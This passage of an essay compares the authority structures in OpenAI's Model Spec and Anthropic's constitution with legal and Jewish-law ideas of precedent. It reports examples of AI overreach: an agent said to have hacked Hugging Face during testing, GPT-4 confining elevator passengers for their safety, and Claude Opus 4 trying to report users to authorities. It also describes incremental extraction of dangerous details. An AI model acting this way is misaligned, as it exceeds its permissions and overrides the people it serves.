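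| User | Users, or defaults in the Spec | Developers and OpenAI can, and users can explicitly replace the defaults |
| Guideline | The Spec | Context is enough, such as a request to talk like a pirate |
| No authority | The model's own earlier messages, quoted text, results from software tools | These normally bind nobody |

A higher instruction prevails over a lower one, and the model must respect the intent behind the higher instruction as well as its wording. The later of two instructions at the same level prevails. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing, which resembles Maimonides's advice to take the strict side when in doubt about Torah law.

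The preference for later instructions resembles the rule that the law follows later authorities, but it has a different justification. Asher ben Yehiel preferred later scholars because they had studied the earlier ones. A user who asks for a long answer and then for a short one has simply changed his mind, as a legislature does when it replaces a statute.

Until September 12, 2025, the top level of OpenAI's Spec was called Platform and had the same authority as the company's system messages. According to the *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI renamed the level and raised its authority to make clear which parts of the Spec no conversation can override.

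OpenAI can change any of its own rules. It publicly commits to certain "red-line" principles, including that its models should not be used to create weapons of mass destruction and that humanity should control how AI is used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the version of October 29, 2026, with the previous one and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority largely unchanged. However, OpenAI now describes the purpose of the root level differently, with less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law. Maimonides gave no court the power to permanently alter the received tradition, whereas OpenAI made its commitment unilaterally and could withdraw it the same way, though readers could see the change by comparing the dated versions.

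Anthropic ranks its texts more simply. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, and Anthropic aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. The constitution should therefore prevail over any narrower guideline that conflicts with it. The constitution applies to the models that Anthropic offers for general use, and some specialized models do not fully fit it.

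When Anthropic released its new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it emphasized that the document explains the company's intentions and the reasons for them. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents these explanations as a help in training. The lists researchers used earlier gave the model instructions with little explanation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) criticizes such lists for lacking anything like the record of debate that helps a court understand a statute.

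Rashbam warned that people often mistake the reason for a verdict when it is given without one, and a model can make the same mistake with an instruction. A model that knows the reason for a rule is more likely to apply it sensibly in an unforeseen situation. But a clever user can also argue with the reason. If Anthropic explains that a rule protects inexperienced people, the user can claim to be an expert.

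### From "extra caution" to "safe completion"

In the April 11, 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to obey users and developers except in categories that "require refusal or extra caution". By October 27, the same sentence ended with "refusal or safe completion". OpenAI explained the change in its September 12 log entry, writing that the new style should make responses near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent.

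Suppose someone asks how to make fireworks at home. A model could simply refuse. With a safe completion, it leaves out the recipe but explains why homemade fireworks injure people and how to arrange a legal display. The exception to obedience remains, but the model acts differently when it applies.

OpenAI changed the April text because it expected better results from a different rule. It did not claim that the text had been a mistake or that circumstances had changed. Judah Nesi'ah's court, by contrast, had to establish how the public behaved before it could lift the ban on gentile oil.

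The September revision also added a rule about side effects, such as files a model deletes while doing another task. OpenAI had released an agent that could act in the world, and it wanted models to prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. In October 2026, OpenAI moved this rule from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Infobae reports that the change came with clearer guidance on authorization.

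Mowshowitz regrets the move, which gave users more power to waive the rule about side effects, although he reports that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, judged that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. The October text also has a root-level rule that a model must treat its side effects as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* connects the revision to the scrutiny that followed OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, during testing.

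OpenAI has also removed rules when the reason for them no longer applied. In August 2026 it deleted guidance meant for older models that did not reason through a problem before answering. Rav Yosef required a second vote to repeal a decree, even after the reason for it had lapsed. OpenAI can take the equivalent step as soon as it notices that a rule is outdated, so its models have less need than medieval Jews had to work out for themselves that a rule no longer applies.

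In October 2026 OpenAI cut most of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks the right style depends on each user's language, culture and preferences. Mowshowitz objects that the cuts also affected instructions to love humanity and be curious, which he does not consider matters of style. OpenAI's reason is a good one for dropping rules about tone, but it does not justify weakening rules about what the model should value, so whether a cut was sound depends on how one classifies the rule.

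In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described one section as covering every intended reason for the company's models to refuse a request. By the end of that year, OpenAI had changed how models refuse and had added rules for teenagers, including kinds of role-play that models should decline. Maimonides also hoped his code would be complete, but he could not issue new editions as often as OpenAI can.

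In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz read the February version as three specifications in one: an order of authority, rules for safety, and rules for performance. OpenAI has since changed the order of authority only slightly, but it has rewritten, moved or dropped many of the rules that depend on it.

### Teaching models by decided cases

Some researchers would rely less on general principles and more on decided cases. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares judging with alignment, the work of getting AI models to follow human requests, preferences and values. Caputo writes that training data guides a language model as precedent guides a judge. The judge looks for a pattern in the precedents and extends it to a new case, much as the model finds patterns in its training data and extends them to a new prompt.

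Judges and AI models both have difficulty when the past supports more than one answer. A judge then chooses among the possible rules by considering justice, policy or principle. A model's most probable answer may be harmful, so its makers train it to give weight to values such as fairness and helpfulness. In both cases, Caputo asks how much the past should bind the present and what role higher values should play.

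Caputo draws on two legal theories. Ronald Dworkin held that judges should interpret the law in light of its underlying principles, which Caputo compares to training a model on a constitution. Cass Sunstein described legal reasoning as analogy from one case to another, which is closer to giving a model a collection of decided cases. Caputo cites a proposal by Feng and colleagues to build such collections for AI, and work by Chen and Zhang that evaluated how people and language models make decisions using precedents. He also discloses that he has since begun working with the researchers behind this approach.

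Training data is less like precedent than Caputo's phrase suggests. A judge can cite a precedent and follow it, distinguish it from her own case, or explain why it was wrong. Training data influences a model whether or not anyone regards the text as an authority, and the model cannot reliably identify which passage led to an answer. In this respect it resembles a judge's upbringing, which affects her decisions although she does not cite it. The collections of cases are closer to precedent, because someone has chosen each case as an example to follow.

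The Model Spec already teaches partly by example. OpenAI writes that its specific instructions serve as a template for handling conflicts between two goals whose relative importance is hard to put into words. But Mowshowitz finds that many examples in the October 2026 version have "overdetermined answers", because several considerations favor the same result. Readers can't learn from such examples which consideration should prevail when honesty, safety and the user's wishes conflict.

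A collection of cases would therefore need to include hard cases and the reasons for each decision. It would also spread mistakes more widely than a single rule, because a model might extend a badly decided case to anything that resembled it. A company can delete the case, but it would also have to find what the model had inferred from it.

Caputo writes about common-law precedent and sets aside systems in which past rulings bind less strictly. Jewish law is one such system, and it is a useful comparison because a model might also consult earlier cases without having to follow them.

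### How consistently models apply the same rule

Binding a model to earlier decisions matters more because models do not always read the same rule in the same way. One example comes from He and colleagues at Princeton University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. These laws forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, and a couple who seemed not to know this insisted on going to the lobby.

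The model locked them in the elevator for their safety. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out because keeping them there might do more harm than good. The duty to prevent harm could justify both decisions.

He and his colleagues trace how such readings enter a model during training. In the method they examine, which Anthropic introduced as Constitutional AI, a model first answers potentially harmful requests. A copy of the model criticizes each answer using a random principle from the constitution, and the first model revises the answer. After several rounds, the researchers train a new model on the revisions. The new model then produces pairs of answers, a model judges which better fits a principle, and these judgments guide further training.

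A model therefore interprets the rules during training, before anyone uses the finished product. If it takes "harm" to mean only physical injury in one round and includes damage to someone's reputation in the next, the new model learns from both readings. He and colleagues compare this step with adjudication and find that training has almost none of the safeguards that courts use to keep interpretation consistent. They say stare decisis is among those largely missing.

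The researchers tested two other methods. In the first, they revised ambiguous rules until interpreters disagreed less about what the rules required, as a legislature or agency might clarify a statute. In the second, they left the rule alone and added instructions on how to read it, like the maxims judges use to interpret statutes. They applied both methods to 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had a panel of interpreters judge whether the responses complied with the rules.

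The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the panel thinks a response complies and the rest think it does not, the entropy in bits is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). With ten interpreters, it is 0 if all agree, about 0.47 if one dissents, and 1 if they split evenly. Both methods reduced entropy significantly.

This is good evidence that better drafting and shared reading instructions make judgments more uniform, but not that the judgments are right, since a panel can agree on a bad reading. The methods also leave the question of precedent open. Neither requires an interpreter to follow an earlier ruling, and agreement within a panel does not show whether next year's model will decide as this year's does.

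Jewish law lost the first method when the Sanhedrin ended, and it often used the second. But scholars used different reading instructions, as the dispute between Karo and Isserles shows. Such instructions produce uniform results only if one body can impose them on everyone, as a company can on its own models.

### Whether a model's own answers should bind it

OpenAI's Model Spec gives the model's earlier messages no authority, and the October 2025 version also tells the model not to let them influence how it interprets higher-level principles. The model therefore owes its past answers less deference than Rava wanted from his students, who were to hear his reasons before rejecting one of his rulings.

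One common argument for binding precedent is that a judge who must follow settled law is harder to pressure. But binding a model to its own past answers could make it easier to pressure. A user might persuade it to reveal one harmless detail of a dangerous procedure, then argue that consistency requires it to reveal the next. If the first answer were a precedent, every small mistake would help the user. Moses Sofer feared the same sequence and tried to prevent the first step by forbidding scholars to relax even a minor custom. OpenAI instead denies that the first step counts as an example.

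To resist such a user, the model must follow the written rule strictly and give almost no weight to what it has said about the rule before. In common-law terms, this is strong vertical precedent with no horizontal precedent. It makes treatment less equal, because two people can ask the same question on the same day and get different answers, and neither can invoke the other's answer as precedent.

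Predictability is another reason to hold models to written rules. OpenAI admits that a model could in theory derive many of its default instructions from broader principles, but thinks that doing so on the spot would make the model's behavior less predictable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that as AI spreads, people need a clear public framework for how it should behave. A framework that changes several times a year is harder to plan around, even if each change improves it.

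Developers and users also rely on how a model behaves now. OpenAI protects this reliance more when it withdraws a model than when it changes a rule. In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice before retiring its o3 model and 30 days before retiring GPT-4.5, while the log announces revisions to the Spec only after they have been made. When the company removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models. A newer model might handle a user's long project differently, as a new judge might when taking over a case from one who has retired.

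A short notice period for new rules would protect much of this reliance without making any rule permanent, though it would be unwise for an urgent safety rule. The Law Lords' concern for contracts and property suggests that notice matters most when a change would cause financial loss. A business that has built a product around a default loses money if the default changes overnight, while a user who liked the AI's old tone can usually ask for it.

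Strongly binding precedent would also preserve bad readings. He and colleagues point to an early principle that models should prefer the response "less risky for humanity in the long run". A model could take this as permission to protect humanity at the user's expense. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it believed they were doing something egregiously immoral, though the company had not explicitly told it to. They do not claim that the principle caused this behavior. However, if models had to follow such a decision in later cases, an accident of interpretation would become a rule that nobody had chosen.

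The user's own past statements are persuasive precedent, nearly in the legal sense, because the model has to take them into account but the user can set them aside. In an example from the October 2026 version, which Infobae describes, a model helping someone compare job offers may use a preference the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but it must show that it is making this assumption so the person can correct it.

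### A lawmaker that trains its own judges

A model can reasonably stick to the text of its rules because its maker can amend them, just as Parliament could correct the Law Lords. This argument depends on how quickly the maker corrects mistakes. OpenAI's log lists revisions of the Spec in September, October and December 2025, and then none until August 2026. A mistaken rule could have lasted eight months, over millions of conversations.

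Many of the methods that Jewish scholars developed substituted for a power to amend. Under Isserles's exception for newly found responsa, for example, a judge acts on a prediction about people who can no longer answer. Mowshowitz quotes a warning against this kind of reasoning from the new Model Spec. A model may point out what a user seems likely to want on reflection, but it may not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI applies the same approach to its own instructions, including those in the Spec.

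The difference is reasonable, because the model can still ask OpenAI. That reason would be weaker in an emergency, when the model has no time to ask, or if the question never reached anyone with the power to change the rule. The 2025 version also lets a model disregard an instruction it suspects is mistaken, and does not limit this to instructions from users. A contradiction between two parts of the Spec might count as such a mistake, much as an error about explicit law voids a ruling. But a model that disregarded a rule merely because it would have written a better one would again be deciding for its makers.

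OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* nevertheless calls for more judgment than before. The company reorganized the text around five values (faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care) because more capable models will face situations that their instructions do not address. In those situations the model most resembles Rava's judge, who must rely on what his own eyes see.

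Even there, the model is not an independent judge, because the company chooses what it learns and trains it to agree with the rules it will later apply. If the model finds a rule convincing, this may show only that the training worked. Rava's students had learned from him, but they could compare his rulings with the Mishnah and with other teachers' rulings. When human judges keep reaffirming a precedent, their agreement is some evidence that it is sound, because each of them could have rejected it.

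Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's October 2026 text requires a model to support correction and shutdown, and to flag any disagreement with human decisions. Nahmanides asked something similar of a scholar who thought the high court was wrong. But that scholar argued his case before his peers, whereas OpenAI alone decides what happens to a model's objection. Anthropic credits several Claude models, along with many people, with contributing to its constitution, so models trained under earlier rules have helped write the rules for their successors.

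The rules also differ in the basis of their authority. Maimonides and Karo traced the Talmud's finality to its acceptance by the people it binds, whereas a behavior specification stays in force even if most users dislike it. The closest thing to acceptance that He and colleagues describe is an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a model. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Some proposals contradicted each other, and the organizers kept those that reached a threshold of agreement across groups with differing opinions. The experiment let members of the public influence one constitution, but a sample of 1,000 people cannot accept a rule on behalf of everyone who uses the model.

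Training can also keep an old decision in effect after its repeal. When OpenAI deletes a sentence from the Spec, the new text applies at once, but a model that learned the old rule may keep acting on it until the company retrains it. CNA reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version and says it is exploring new training methods. The gap between the Spec and a model's behavior resembles the gap between a legal code and a custom such as avoiding legumes, which people learn at home rather than from a book.

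Critics of a custom can name what they oppose, but a habit that an AI model keeps from an earlier rule may go unnoticed until someone tests for it. The company then has to change the model as well as the text of the rule. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because the company's monitoring tools had detected an increase in flagged content. The update was meant only to improve the length of the model's answers.
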